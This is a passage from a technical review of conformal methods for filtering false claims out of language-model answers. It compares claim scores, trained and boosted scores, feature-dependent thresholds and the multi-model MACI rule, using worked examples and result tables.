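The four scores also weren't fully separate in the medical test. The filter's threshold varied with features of each answer, including the average and spread of its self-evaluation probabilities. So even when the filter ranked claims by order of appearance, its threshold could still depend on how doubtful the answer as a whole looked according to those probabilities.

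At a fixed α of 0.1, the frequency score kept an average of 24% of the medical claims, and a tuned combination of the four scores kept more. Cherian and colleagues also say that frequency performs better than the other three scores, which need less computation because they don't require sampling new answers. They used frequency for most of their main results on biographies.

All the scores tracked the truth less well on biographies than on medical answers. The filter could rarely guarantee a probability above 50% that a filtered biography contained no false claims, so even one of the strongest guarantees in that test has little practical value.

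### Comparisons from 2026

The cleanest of the newer tests is also one of the narrowest. Emmenegger and colleagues compared two ways of getting a score from the same model, GPT-4o. In one, GPT-4o wrote a rating from 0 to 1. In the other, it chose between the letters T for true, F for false and N for a statement that makes no factual claim, and the score was

s(c) = [P(T) + P(N)] / [P(T) + P(N) + P(F)].

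Llama-3.3-70B wrote biographies of 682 people and other entities. GPT-5.4, given the matching Wikipedia article in its prompt, labeled each sentence. Each of ten random splits used 50 entities for testing and the rest for calibration.

Both scores met the coverage targets. The small advantage of the token probabilities at high targets, mentioned earlier, was in the share of non-empty answers without errors. This probably means that they also left fewer answers empty. With N as the non-empty rate and S as non-vacuous factuality, the share of all answers with an error is N × (1 − S). If that product is 5% for both scores, an S of 90% implies that 50% of answers keep some text, while an S of 92% implies 62.5%. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

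Emmenegger and colleagues' own method, which selects whole answers instead of deleting claims, gave about equally useful results with both scores. It samples 20 answers to a prompt, multiplies the claim scores within each one, and draws from the answers whose product passes a calibrated threshold, with some probability of declining to answer. Their mathematics test with GPT-4o-mini also showed only small differences, but it is harder to interpret because their descriptions of it conflict. According to the text, they replaced both the answering model and the scorer, but according to the figure caption, they replaced only the scorer.

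*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* compares six scores based on token probabilities. Three open models each wrote 300 answers on each of eight topics, such as biographies, cities and films, and GPT-4o labeled the claims. The paper measures how well each score detects false claims, using the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Between 14% and 19% of the claims were false, so a random score would have a PR-AUC of roughly 0.14 to 0.19.

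| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| TokenSAR | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Maximum probability | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

CCP, which groups alternative words by meaning, did best on all three models. Pointwise mutual information was no better than chance.

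We can't tell from this ranking which score would keep the most claims. PR-AUC for false claims rises a lot when a score places obvious errors at the very bottom of the ranking, whereas a conformal threshold depends on the false claims near the top. The study ran only CCP through the conformal filter. At an 80% target, the filter kept an average of about 16% of Mistral's claims and 17% of Gemma's across the eight topics, or roughly four or five claims per answer.

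### The results together

The table lists these experiments along with Chen and colleagues' comparison of entailment scores with stated confidence. Where a study doesn't report retention for each score, the last column describes the closest result.

| Study | Answers from | Labels from | α | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024, biographies | GPT-4 | People | 0.2 | Frequency: about 50% |
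| Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024, Natural Questions | GPT-4 | People | About 0.1 | Frequency: about 75% |
| Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024, MATH | GPT-4 | People | About 0.1 | Frequency: about 90% |
| Cherian and colleagues, 2024, medical | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.1 | Frequency: 24% |
| Cherian and colleagues, 2024, medical, four scores | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Varies by answer | Markedly fewer with self-evaluation probability |
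| Chen and colleagues, 2026, biographies | Models with a reference text | GPT-5-nano | 0.1 | Low power for all scores |
| *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, 2026, eight topics | Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o | 0.2 | CCP: 16% and 17% |
| Emmenegger and colleagues, 2026, biographies | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.4 | Several | Similar usefulness with both scores |

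The last column can't be used to rank the scores, because results for frequency scores differ widely between studies. On biographies at an 80% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score kept about half the claims, while the one that Noh and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies kept 2%. CCP kept 18% of the claims in Mistral's biographies and 20% in Gemma's, so frequency looks far better or far worse than CCP depending on which frequency result is used.

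The number of errors in the original answers can cause gaps this large by itself. Suppose a score always has an AUROC of 0.8 and is normally distributed for both true and false claims. With a large calibration set and an 80% target, the share of true claims it keeps still depends on how many false claims the answers contain.

| False claims per answer | True claims kept |
|---|---|
| None in half of the answers, one in the other half | 83% |
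| One | 64% |
| Five | 30% |
| Ten | 21% |

The score separates true from false claims equally well in every row. A developer who switched to a more accurate model could therefore see retention rise sharply and wrongly attribute the increase to a new score.

The prompt can also change the number of errors. Emmenegger and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to include only facts it was confident about, with one fact per sentence. At least about 40% of its biographies were free of errors before filtering, compared with about 25% of GPT-4's in Mohri and Hashimoto's test. The difference could come from the model, the prompt, the people chosen as subjects or the labels.

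Labels have a large effect because one wrong label can change the safe threshold for a whole answer. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction* compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgments on 40 claims and found that they mostly agreed, and that GPT-4o's mistakes were usually true claims marked as false. If a labeler wrongly rejects each true claim with an independent 2% chance, about a third of answers with 20 true claims will contain at least one such mistake. A good score will often rank these claims highly because they are true, and the filter will then raise its threshold to remove them. Even a score that ranked every claim correctly would therefore appear to make confident errors.

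## Can a score be trained to keep more claims?

The comparisons above used each claim score unchanged. A developer with extra labeled answers can also adjust the score itself, for instance by changing the weight it gives to agreement across samples and to the self-evaluation probability. Boosting means tuning such parameters so that more claims survive filtering at a fixed error level. In the main test on medical answers, a boosted combination of four scores kept 39% of the claims, compared with 24% for the frequency score alone, but not all of that gain came from the tuning.

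### Predicting labels is a different goal

The obvious way to train a score is to fit a classifier, such as logistic regression, to claims labeled true or false. The usual training loss, log loss, is the sum of −ln p for each true claim with score p and −ln(1 − p) for each false one. It depends on the scores of all claims, but a filter's threshold depends only on the highest-scored false claims.

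Suppose a change in the weights lowers the scores of ten false claims from 0.30 to 0.10 and raises the score of another false claim from 0.80 to 0.95. The ten decreases reduce the loss by 2.5 and the one increase adds 1.4, so training keeps the change. If that one claim sets the filter's threshold, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and the filter also deletes every true claim with a score between them.

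The conflict would be milder if the classifier could learn each claim's true probability. But a score with a handful of weights will always get some claims wrong, and the training goal affects which ones. *Training conformal predictors* (Colombo and Vovk, 2020) reports early evidence of this from a handwritten-digit classifier with one adjustable parameter. Choosing the parameter to sharpen the conformal predictions gave better conformal predictors than choosing it to minimize prediction error.

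### Conformal training

Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, turned this idea into a general method called conformal training. They worked mainly with image classifiers. A conformal classifier returns a set of labels, such as "cat or dog", that contains the right one with a chosen probability, so smaller sets are more useful. Each training step imitates the whole procedure:

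1. Split a batch of training images in half.
2. Compute a threshold from the first half.
3. Form label sets for the second half and measure their average size.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the sets smaller.

Step 4 requires a gradient, but each label is either in the set or out of it. A tiny change in the parameters usually moves no label across the threshold, so the set stays the same. Stutz and colleagues replace the in-or-out decision with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and find the threshold with a smooth version of sorting. After training, they discard the training thresholds and calibrate an ordinary conformal classifier on separate data, which restores the exact guarantee.

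The table gives average set sizes at α = 0.01. The middle column is for an earlier method by Bellotti that holds the threshold fixed during training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed threshold | Conformal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.23 | 2.70 | 2.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.05 | 1.90 | 1.69 |
| EMNIST | 2.66 | 3.48 | 2.66 |
| CIFAR10 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| CIFAR100 | 10.63 | 10.91 | 10.78 |

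The gains from conformal training are uneven. On CIFAR100, it beat ordinary training only with an extra loss term, which reduced the set size to 10.44. Holding the threshold fixed often made the sets larger. When Stutz and colleagues trained models from scratch, accuracy could fall by 2% to 6% even as the sets shrank, so the best classifier for picking one label was not the best one for conformal prediction.

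Training failed to converge on MNIST with batches of 100 images. A batch of that size leaves 50 images for calibration, so the smallest usable α is 1/51, about twice the target of 0.01.

### Differentiating the number of claims kept

For a claim filter, the quantity to maximize is the number of claims that score above the threshold in held-out answers. Write s_θ(c) for the score of claim c with parameters θ. The threshold is τ(θ), because changing the parameters also changes the scores of the false claims that set it. The smooth version of the count is

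K(θ) = sum over claims c of σ((s_θ(c) − τ(θ))/T),

where σ is the sigmoid and the temperature T controls how closely it resembles a sharp cutoff. Its derivative is

K′(θ) = sum over claims c of (1/T) × σ′((s_θ(c) − τ(θ))/T) × (s′_θ(c) − τ′(θ)).

The factor σ′ is large only when a claim's score is near the threshold, so training concentrates on claims that the filter narrowly keeps or deletes. The last factor is the change in the margin by which a claim's score exceeds the threshold.

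In a small example with one parameter, w, the score is w times the frequency score plus (1 − w) times the self-evaluation probability.

| Claim | Frequency | Self-evaluation | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim that sets τ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| True claim 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| True claim 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| True claim 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

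At w = 0.5, the filter keeps only claim 1. Lowering w to 0.4 raises claim 2's score by 0.03 and lowers the threshold by 0.04, so the filter keeps claim 2 as well. With T = 0.05, the smooth count rises from 1.22 to 1.59. At w = 0.5, claim 2 contributes over four times as much to the gradient as claim 1, and claim 3 contributes almost nothing.

If training had held the threshold at 0.60, claim 2 would still have fallen below it, with a score of 0.58. Worse, adding 0.1 to every score would have appeared to keep more claims, but recalibration would raise the threshold by the same 0.1 and cancel the gain.

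### One answer carries the threshold's gradient

When all prompts share one threshold, τ is the safe threshold of one calibration answer, which is the score of one false claim in that answer. In the example, τ′ is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Even if there were a thousand other calibration answers, they would only help determine which claim sets the threshold and would not contribute to τ′.

This makes the gradient unreliable. Suppose the next-lower safe threshold comes from a false claim with a frequency of 0.38 and a self-evaluation probability of 0.80. The claim scores 0.59 at w = 0.5 but 0.63 at w = 0.4. If no other answer changes places, this claim now sets the threshold at 0.63, and the filter deletes claim 2 after all, which can't be predicted from the gradient at w = 0.5.

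Noorani, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction*, prove that larger batches stabilize the estimated threshold but not its estimated gradient, which still comes from one example. The correct gradient is an average over all the examples that could sit exactly at the threshold. Their method estimates that average separately from the threshold, and on image datasets it converged faster and produced smaller label sets. The same instability should affect claim filters with a single threshold, where the false claims near the threshold may have little in common.

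### What training does to groups of prompts

With a single threshold, training can also keep more text by leaving more errors in the responses some users get. Suppose 80% of prompts are about famous people and 20% about obscure ones, and the target is for 90% of responses to contain no errors. A filter that leaves no errors in the first group and errors in half of the second meets the target, since 20% × 50% = 10%. If convincing errors are concentrated in the obscure biographies, removing them requires a high threshold, which removes more text across all prompts. Training a score only to maximize total retention may therefore leave those errors in.

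Cherian and colleagues demonstrated the effect on simulated data, using intervals for a number whose spread grew steeply with one feature. They compared conformal training with their own method, conditional boosting, which tunes the score while letting the threshold vary with features of the prompt and answer. Conformal training sometimes gave shorter intervals, but its coverage was extremely poor where the spread was large. Conditional boosting kept coverage close to the target throughout.

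### Thresholds that depend on features

The varying threshold comes from Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. For an answer with features x, such as its length and the dataset its question came from, the threshold is a weighted sum, τ(x) = β · x. Quantile regression chooses the weights β. If an answer's safe threshold is r, the loss is

- (1 − α) × (r − τ(x)) if the threshold is too low, and
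- α × (τ(x) − r) if it is too high.

At α = 0.1, a threshold that is too low adds nine times as much loss per unit of error as one that is too high, so the total loss is smallest when about 90% of the safe thresholds lie at or below the fitted values.

To make the guarantee exact for finite samples, the method adds the new answer, with a guessed safe threshold, to the regression. It then finds the largest guess that does not exceed the fitted threshold. If the only feature is a constant, this gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

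With features that mark groups of prompts, the guarantee holds within every group, even if the groups overlap. For G groups and n calibration answers, coverage in a group that makes up a share p of prompts is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + G/((n + 1)p).

With five groups and 1,000 calibration answers, the possible excess over the target is 1 percentage point for a group containing half the prompts and 10 points for one containing 5%. Small groups may therefore lose more text than the target requires. Gibbs and colleagues also give a randomized version that meets the target exactly.

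The share of claims kept can differ between groups even when coverage is the same. On biographies, the varying threshold kept more claims about people with popular Wikipedia pages and fewer about people with rarely viewed ones.

### The derivative of a varying threshold

Quantile regression is a linear program, which means that it minimizes a linear cost under linear constraints. A linear program has a best solution at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. Here, a corner is a fit that passes exactly through as many answers as there are features. Call this small set of answers B. Their features X_B and safe thresholds r_B determine the weights, so a new answer with features x gets the threshold

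τ(x) = x · X_B⁻¹ r_B(θ).

A small enough change in θ changes the safe thresholds but not which answers belong to B. The features don't depend on θ at all. Cherian and colleagues use this to prove their Proposition 3.1:

τ′(x) = x · X_B⁻¹ r′_B(θ).

With only a constant feature, B contains one answer and the formula reduces to the earlier example. With a constant and the length of the prompt, B contains two answers. Suppose their prompts are 100 and 300 characters long and their safe thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6. For a prompt of 200 characters, the fitted line gives a threshold of 0.5, and the gradient is the average of the two answers' gradients. For 400 characters, the line gives 0.7, and the gradient is 1.5 times the second answer's gradient minus 0.5 times the first's. Lowering the score of the false claim in the first answer would lower that answer's safe threshold, which would make the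 line steeper and raise the threshold for prompts longer than 300 characters.

The proposition requires a finite threshold and a unique solution that is not on the boundary between two choices of B. Tied scores can violate the second condition, but adding a little random noise fixes that.

### The training loop

Conditional boosting repeats these steps on a set of labeled answers reserved for training:

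1. Split the answers at random into two parts.
2. Score all the claims with the current parameters and find the safe thresholds in the first part.
3. Fit the quantile regression and compute a threshold for each answer in the second part.
4. Compute the smooth count of claims kept in the second part.
5. Take a gradient step that increases the count.

In the exact version, step 3 fits a separate regression for every answer in the second part, because each answer has to be added to the data in turn. The experiments used a faster approximation that fits one regression to the first part alone and applies it to every answer in the second. This makes the training gradient slightly wrong but doesn't affect the guarantee, because the final calibration uses new answers and the exact method. Splitting the data again at every step keeps changing B, which should also reduce the noise from relying on a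 few answers.

The count in step 4 includes every claim the filter keeps, true or false. At a strict error level, few false claims get through, so the count is close to the number of true claims kept. When the guarantee allows several errors per answer, training can partly reward the score for keeping false claims.

### The medical result

Cherian and colleagues combined four scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo's medical answers in a weighted sum and trained the weights. The scores were frequency, stated confidence, order of appearance and self-evaluation probability. They used 1,421 questions for training, 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing. The threshold depended on the lengths of the prompt and the answer, the average and spread of the answer's frequency scores, and the source dataset.

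At α = 0.1, with no false claims allowed, the boosted score kept an average of 39% of the claims, while frequency alone kept 24%. Both scores used the same kind of varying threshold, so the filtering rule doesn't explain the gap. However, the weights came from a single training set, so the results don't show how much the gain depends on the questions in it.

The 15-point gap reflects both the three additional scores and the tuning. An experiment in the paper's appendix separates the two effects by starting from an equal-weight average of the four scores. Cherian and colleagues report that boosting still improved retention substantially, though they plot the results without giving numbers. Tuning therefore helps beyond adding more scores, but the gap can't be divided between the two.

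Equal weights may also be an easy baseline to beat. If an order score runs from 0 to 19 and the others stay between −1 and 1, the order score dominates the average, and part of the tuning corrects for the difference in scale. Logistic regression on the same four scores would be a stronger baseline, because it also corrects for scale and uses the same labels.

The paper's best-looking example combines a boosted score with an error level relaxed to keep more text. The answer about the shingles vaccine, which the frequency score reduced to almost nothing, now survives nearly whole, but its guarantee is 63% instead of 90%.

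### Biographies with up to three errors

The biography experiment better isolates the effect of tuning. Cherian and colleagues left out the frequency score and combined the three scores that take less compute. They compared boosted weights with equal weights at α = 0.1, using 7,246 biographies for calibration and 381 for testing. Boosting raised retention, and since both versions used the same three scores, the gain came from the weights.

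The filter could leave up to three false claims in each biography, so the retention figures aren't comparable with those from the medical test. Cherian and colleagues allowed these errors because the scores were poor at predicting which biography claims were true. Tuning can reweight the scores but can't add information that none of them contains.

### What training costs in labels

A labeled answer used for training can't be used for calibration. With 2,354 calibration answers and a 90% target, the long-run coverage of a single threshold has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 percentage points. Adding the 1,421 training questions to the calibration set would reduce it to 0.5, so they were more useful for training. But if a developer has only 100 labeled answers, using half for training would raise the standard deviation from about 3 points to 4, and 50 answers would contain few of the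 high-scoring errors that matter for the threshold.

Changing the error level doesn't always require retraining. Stutz and colleagues trained a classifier for α = 0.01 on EMNIST and then calibrated it at α = 0.001, where its label sets were still 13% smaller than those from ordinary training.

### Many features and few answers

A later experiment shows how much harder training is with little data. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, trained a score for reasoning problems, using a filter that keeps a claim only if it also keeps every claim that claim depends on. They made this rule differentiable too, so the gradient accounts for deleting a step along with the steps built on it.

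For 202 competition mathematics problems solved by GPT-5-mini, they trained a linear score with 30 features, including frequency, the claim's position, the mathematical topic and measures of how the claim connects to others, such as reachability. The table shows the average number of claims kept, out of an average of 7.3. Where they give two sets of frequency results, the table uses the higher set.

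| α | Frequency | Reachability alone | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.73 | 1.60 | 1.76 |
| 0.05 | 1.44 | 2.16 | 2.31 |
| 0.08 | 2.31 | 3.26 | 3.69 |
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 4.18 | 5.99 |

The headline gain of 141% comes from the first row, where retention rises from 10% to 24% of the claims. Replacing frequency with reachability, without any training, gives about 84% of that improvement. At α = 0.10, the same replacement gives only about a third of the improvement, so combining features matters more there.

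Reachability may also have succeeded because of how Hittesdorf and colleagues built the dataset. They treated wholly hallucinated solutions as incoherent, which affects the connection measures, and they warn that the learned score may not work on reasoning that is well structured but wrong. In one problem where all 12 claims were true, the trained score kept nine and frequency kept none, because GPT-5-mini rarely used the same valid method twice. For one claim that only the trained score kept, most of the score came from the claim's position and connections, which are weak evidence that the mathematics is right.

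On FELM, a set of 710 problems in mathematics, science, reasoning and world knowledge, the gains were smaller and not consistent.

| α | Claims kept, frequency | Claims kept, trained score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.1% | 17.9% |
| 0.03 | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| 0.05 | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| 0.08 | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| 0.10 | 68.9% | 71.2% |

At α = 0.08, the trained score lost text partly because its coverage was 93.6%, above the 92% target. Training settings were also chosen separately for each α, and the score used 7 features for α up to 0.08 and 20 above that, so small differences between rows mean little.

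Two of their comparisons bear on the choice of training goal. In the first, they trained XGBoost, a standard classifier built from decision trees, on the same features to predict which claims were correct, and it kept almost no claims at strict targets. This fits the argument against training on labels, but the result could also come from using a tree model, which can overfit the roughly 1,000 claims in each training set and often gives many claims the same score. In the second, they applied Cherian and colleagues' boosting to the same features without modeling the links between claims, and it did worse than the untrained frequency score. Overfitting is a likely explanation, because this test fitted up to 30 weights to about 140 mathematics problems, whereas Cherian and colleagues had fitted four weights to 1,421 answers.

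Hittesdorf and colleagues limited overfitting by using a linear score and stopping training when results on a validation set no longer improved. Overfitting normally lowers retention but not coverage, provided that calibration uses fresh answers. They describe training, validation and test sets but no separate calibration set, so the final threshold apparently came from answers that had influenced the score. Measured coverage never fell more than half a point below the target, but the theorem doesn't apply to a threshold set this way.

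One result shows how far the two training goals can diverge. At α = 0.09, the trained score kept twice as many claims as frequency on the mathematics problems, although it gave true claims a lower average score than false ones. This is possible because a filter compares each claim's score with a threshold and doesn't use averages. If every false claim scores 0.5, while 60% of true claims score 0.6 and the rest score 0.1, the true claims average only 0.4. Keeping only claims that score above 0.5 still removes every false claim and keeps 60% of the true ones.

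### Tuning the threshold instead

A developer who can't change the score can tune how the threshold varies between prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* does this in effect by dividing each claim's uncertainty by a value that a small neural network predicts from the prompt. With one shared threshold, coverage was too high for answers about inventions and too low for answers about landmarks, and the adjustment brought both closer to the target. It was meant to make coverage more even rather than to keep more text. The network also needs its own share of the labeled answers, so the experiment used 300 answers per topic instead of the usual 100.

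Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, choose the varying threshold specifically to make prediction sets smaller. The equivalent for a claim filter would be to accept more errors where strictness costs the most text. Suppose half of the prompts are about famous people and half about obscure ones, and a filter keeps these shares of the claims:

| Coverage within the group | Famous people | Obscure people |
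|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 5% |
| 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 85% | 82% | 45% |

Aiming for 90% coverage in both groups keeps an average of 50% of claims. Aiming for 95% with famous people and 85% with obscure ones keeps 57.5%, and overall coverage is still 90%. Biographies of obscure people would then be less reliable, so the method lets the developer require the target coverage within chosen groups. It can then trade errors only between prompts in the same group.

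The algorithm alternates between adjusting the threshold function to shrink the sets and adjusting weights that penalize missing the coverage requirements. Unlike ordinary calibration, it meets the requirements only up to an error that depends on the amount of data, and a threshold function that is too flexible can overfit. Kiyani and colleagues found that the method could further shrink sets from a classifier already trained with conformal training, so tuning the score and tuning the threshold can complement each other. Their test with a language model used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how much more text the method would keep in a claim filter.

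## Does combining several models, or judging claims jointly, keep more?

The methods in the previous section tuned the score or the threshold, but most still compared each claim's score with a cutoff. Noh and colleagues also changed that step with Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference (MACI), which averages ratings from three language models, then multiplies the scores within an answer to decide how many claims to keep. At a 90% target, MACI kept half the claims in medical answers, while their version of Cherian and colleagues' varying threshold kept 31%. A test with one shared score suggests that most of this gain came from the filtering rule rather than the extra models.

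### Three models, one score

The three models are Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. Each reads the user's prompt and one claim, then writes a probability that the claim is true. The claim's score is a weighted average of the three probabilities.

Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes. If one model scores a false claim at 0.95 and the other two score it at 0.50 and 0.35, their equally weighted average is 0.60. Noh and colleagues found that the models often flagged different false medical claims. A misconception that all three models share would still get a high score.

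The method chooses the weights using a separate set of labeled answers. The developer sets the share of true claims to keep, for example 90%. For each candidate set of weights, the method finds the cutoff that 90% of true claims pass and counts the false claims that also pass. It picks the weights that let through the fewest false claims. Noh and colleagues avoid fitting the weights directly to the true-or-false labels because they expect this to make the scores overconfident.

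This goal resembles filtering more closely than log loss does. However, a cutoff that 90% of true claims pass is far more lenient than a strict filter's threshold, so the chosen weights may do little about the few false claims with the highest scores. Still, in tests on medical answers, a plain average of the models retained more than a single model, and the weighted average retained the most.

### Multiplying the scores

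MACI sorts an answer's claims from highest score to lowest and multiplies the scores as it goes. It keeps claims while the running product stays at or above a threshold (0.9 in this example).

| Claim | Score | Running product | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | No |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | No |

If the scores were true probabilities and the claims were independent, the running product would be the probability that every claim so far is true. The first three claims would all be true with 91% probability, and adding the fourth would lower this to 73%. Someone who accepts a 10% risk of error could therefore keep only the first three.

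Stopping there leaves about one percentage point of the accepted risk unused. MACI uses it by keeping the next claim in a random fraction of cases. In this example, it keeps the fourth claim with probability (0.912 − 0.900)/(0.912 − 0.730), about 7%, which brings the chance of an error-free answer to exactly 90%.

Real scores aren't true probabilities, so MACI sets the threshold by conformal calibration. Apart from the random step, an answer's safe threshold is now the running product at its highest-scored false claim. If claim 3 were false, the safe threshold would be 0.91. Each calibration answer still yields one number, so the usual ranking argument applies and the guarantee holds for any fixed score. With perfect probabilities, a 90% target would give a threshold of about 0.9, and overconfident scores raise it.

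Noh and colleagues object to the dependence on one extreme claim, which the product only partly removes. The safe threshold of 0.91 reflects the two true claims above the false one, but the highest-scored false claim still determines where the multiplication stops. If a false claim ranks first with a score of 0.99, the safe threshold is about 0.99 under either rule.

### Why the values of the scores matter

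A plain threshold applies the same cutoff to each claim, however many claims the answer contains. Suppose an answer has ten claims that each score 0.97. A plain threshold of 0.96 keeps all ten, although the chance that they are all true is only 74% if the scores are accurate and the claims are independent. MACI with a threshold of 0.9 keeps three, because a fourth would lower the product of the scores to 0.89.

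MACI therefore also depends on the scale of the scores, whereas a calibrated plain threshold depends only on their order. Suppose the threshold comes from a false claim that ranks first in its answer with a score of 0.80, and a new answer has three claims at 0.90. The table, which ignores the random step, shows what happens if a developer halves every score and recalibrates.

| Scores | Threshold | Running products | MACI keeps | Plain threshold keeps |
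|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 | 2 | 3 |
| Halved | 0.40 | 0.45, 0.20, 0.09 | 1 | 3 |

Halving every score shrinks the product again with each additional claim, so this hurts long lists most. Squaring every score would change nothing, because it also squares every running product and the threshold. A method that improves calibration but not ranking could therefore help MACI, even though it does little for a plain threshold. DINCO improved calibration in this way compared with agreement across samples.

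### The retention theorem

Noh and colleagues' Theorem 3 connects the accuracy of the scores to retention. Let p\*(c) be the true probability that claim c is correct, p̂(c) its estimated score, and R(p, τ) the retention with score p and threshold τ. The theorem assumes that few claims have a true probability very close to the threshold:

P(|p\*(c) − τ| ≤ ε) ≤ Cε^β for every ε > 0.

It then states that

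|R(p̂, τ) − R(p\*, τ)| ≤ E[(p̂ − p\*)²]/ε² + Cε^β.

The proof considers claims for which p̂ and p\* fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For each, either p\* is within ε of the threshold, which the second term of the bound covers, or p̂ differs from p\* by more than ε, which the first term covers. With the best choice of ε, the bound is proportional to the mean squared error raised to the power β/(β + 2). If β = 1, halving the bound requires reducing the mean squared error to an eighth of its value.

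The bound can be very loose. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the scores have a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound allows a retention gap of about 65 percentage points for a threshold near the middle.

More seriously, the proof covers a simpler filter than MACI, one that applies a fixed threshold to each claim separately, with no product and no calibration. With calibration, lower squared error also need not mean higher retention, as the halved scores above show for a plain threshold. The theorem gives a reason to want accurate probabilities, but MACI's advantage has to be shown by experiment.

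### Retention on medical answers and biographies

Noh and colleagues took 2,000 answers from each of Cherian and colleagues' two datasets. They used 1,500 to choose weights and thresholds and 500 to test, and repeated each test 30 times. The plain and varying thresholds used frequency scores, while MACI used its three models. The table shows the share of claims kept.

| Dataset and target | Plain threshold | Varying threshold | MACI |
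|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical, 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical, 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies, 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies, 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies, 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

Coverage was within two percentage points of the target in every case, so the retention figures are comparable. MACI kept more text throughout, but at a 90% target it still deleted three quarters of the claims in biographies.

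Results on a third dataset, ExpertQA, are harder to interpret. At a 90% target, MACI's overall retention was 15%, yet it was 21% or 22% in each of the three subject areas that make up the dataset. If these figures came from the same filtered answers, the overall average couldn't be lower than all three. A different threshold for the overall figure might explain this, but the paper doesn't mention one. The plain threshold also gave 91% coverage at all three targets, including 95%, although a correctly calibrated filter should reach its target on average.

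### The same score for every method

Noh and colleagues ran all three filters on the same frequency scores for the medical answers to separate the effect of the rule from that of the ensemble. They grouped the answers by an index of false-claim risk, which rises with features such as length, numbers and words like "always". The table shows those results at a 90% target alongside those for the full method.

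| Risk group | Plain threshold, frequency | Varying threshold, frequency | MACI's rule, frequency | MACI with three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 41% | 49% | 52% |
| Medium | 3% | 39% | 46% | 46% |
| High | 1% | 22% | 36% | 41% |

When both used the same score, MACI's rule kept 7 to 14 percentage points more claims than the varying threshold. Replacing the frequency score with the three-model ensemble added at most 5 points. The ensemble helped somewhat more for low-risk answers at an 80% target, raising retention from 70% to 78%. It is also cheaper than repeated sampling, so a developer might prefer it even where retention is the same.

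MACI's separate threshold for each group could explain part of its advantage, but it would have changed little in the medium-risk group, where the plain threshold already had 89% coverage. The varying threshold is the more useful comparison because it adapts to each answer without multiplying any scores. It achieves most of MACI's improvement over the plain threshold.

Separate thresholds can make coverage unstable when the groups are small. With 24 groups, MACI's coverage within each group was close to the target on average but varied widely between runs. Sharing thresholds within eight clusters of similar groups made coverage steadier, but some groups then missed the target.

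### Does the code follow the rule?

Unlike the main text, an appendix describes code that starts with the lowest-scored claim and multiplies values of 1 − p, where p is a claim's score. Noh and colleagues say that working with logarithms in this way preserves the filter's choices, but the resulting products are not equivalent to the main text's. For the five claims in the first example, the main text's products begin 0.99, 0.96 and 0.91, while the appendix's begin 0.40, 0.08 and 0.004. If the probabilities are accurate and the claims are independent, the main text's product estimates the chance that the most reliable claims are all true, while the appendix's estimates the chance that the most doubtful claims are all false.

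If the code follows the appendix, the retention figures come from a different rule than the one in the main text. They could still be correct, since calibration can make many rules valid and the measured coverage was close to the target. But they would be weak evidence for multiplying the probabilities of the kept claims. A developer who implements the main text's rule should measure its retention again.

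A smaller discrepancy is that the proofs use (n + 1)(1 − α) to find the threshold's place among the safe thresholds, but the published algorithms use n(1 − α). With 100 calibration answers and a 90% target, the algorithms take the 90th smallest value instead of the 91st, which lowers the guaranteed coverage to 90/101, or 89.1%. With several hundred answers per group, the loss is a fraction of a percentage point.

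### Showing the models all the claims

Multiplying the scores treats the claims as independent, but many are closely linked. "She was born in 1942" and "she turned 80 in 2022" are probably both true or both false. If each has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.81, while the chance that both are true may be close to 0.9. The exact formula for two claims is

P(both true) = P(first true) × P(second true, given that the first is true).

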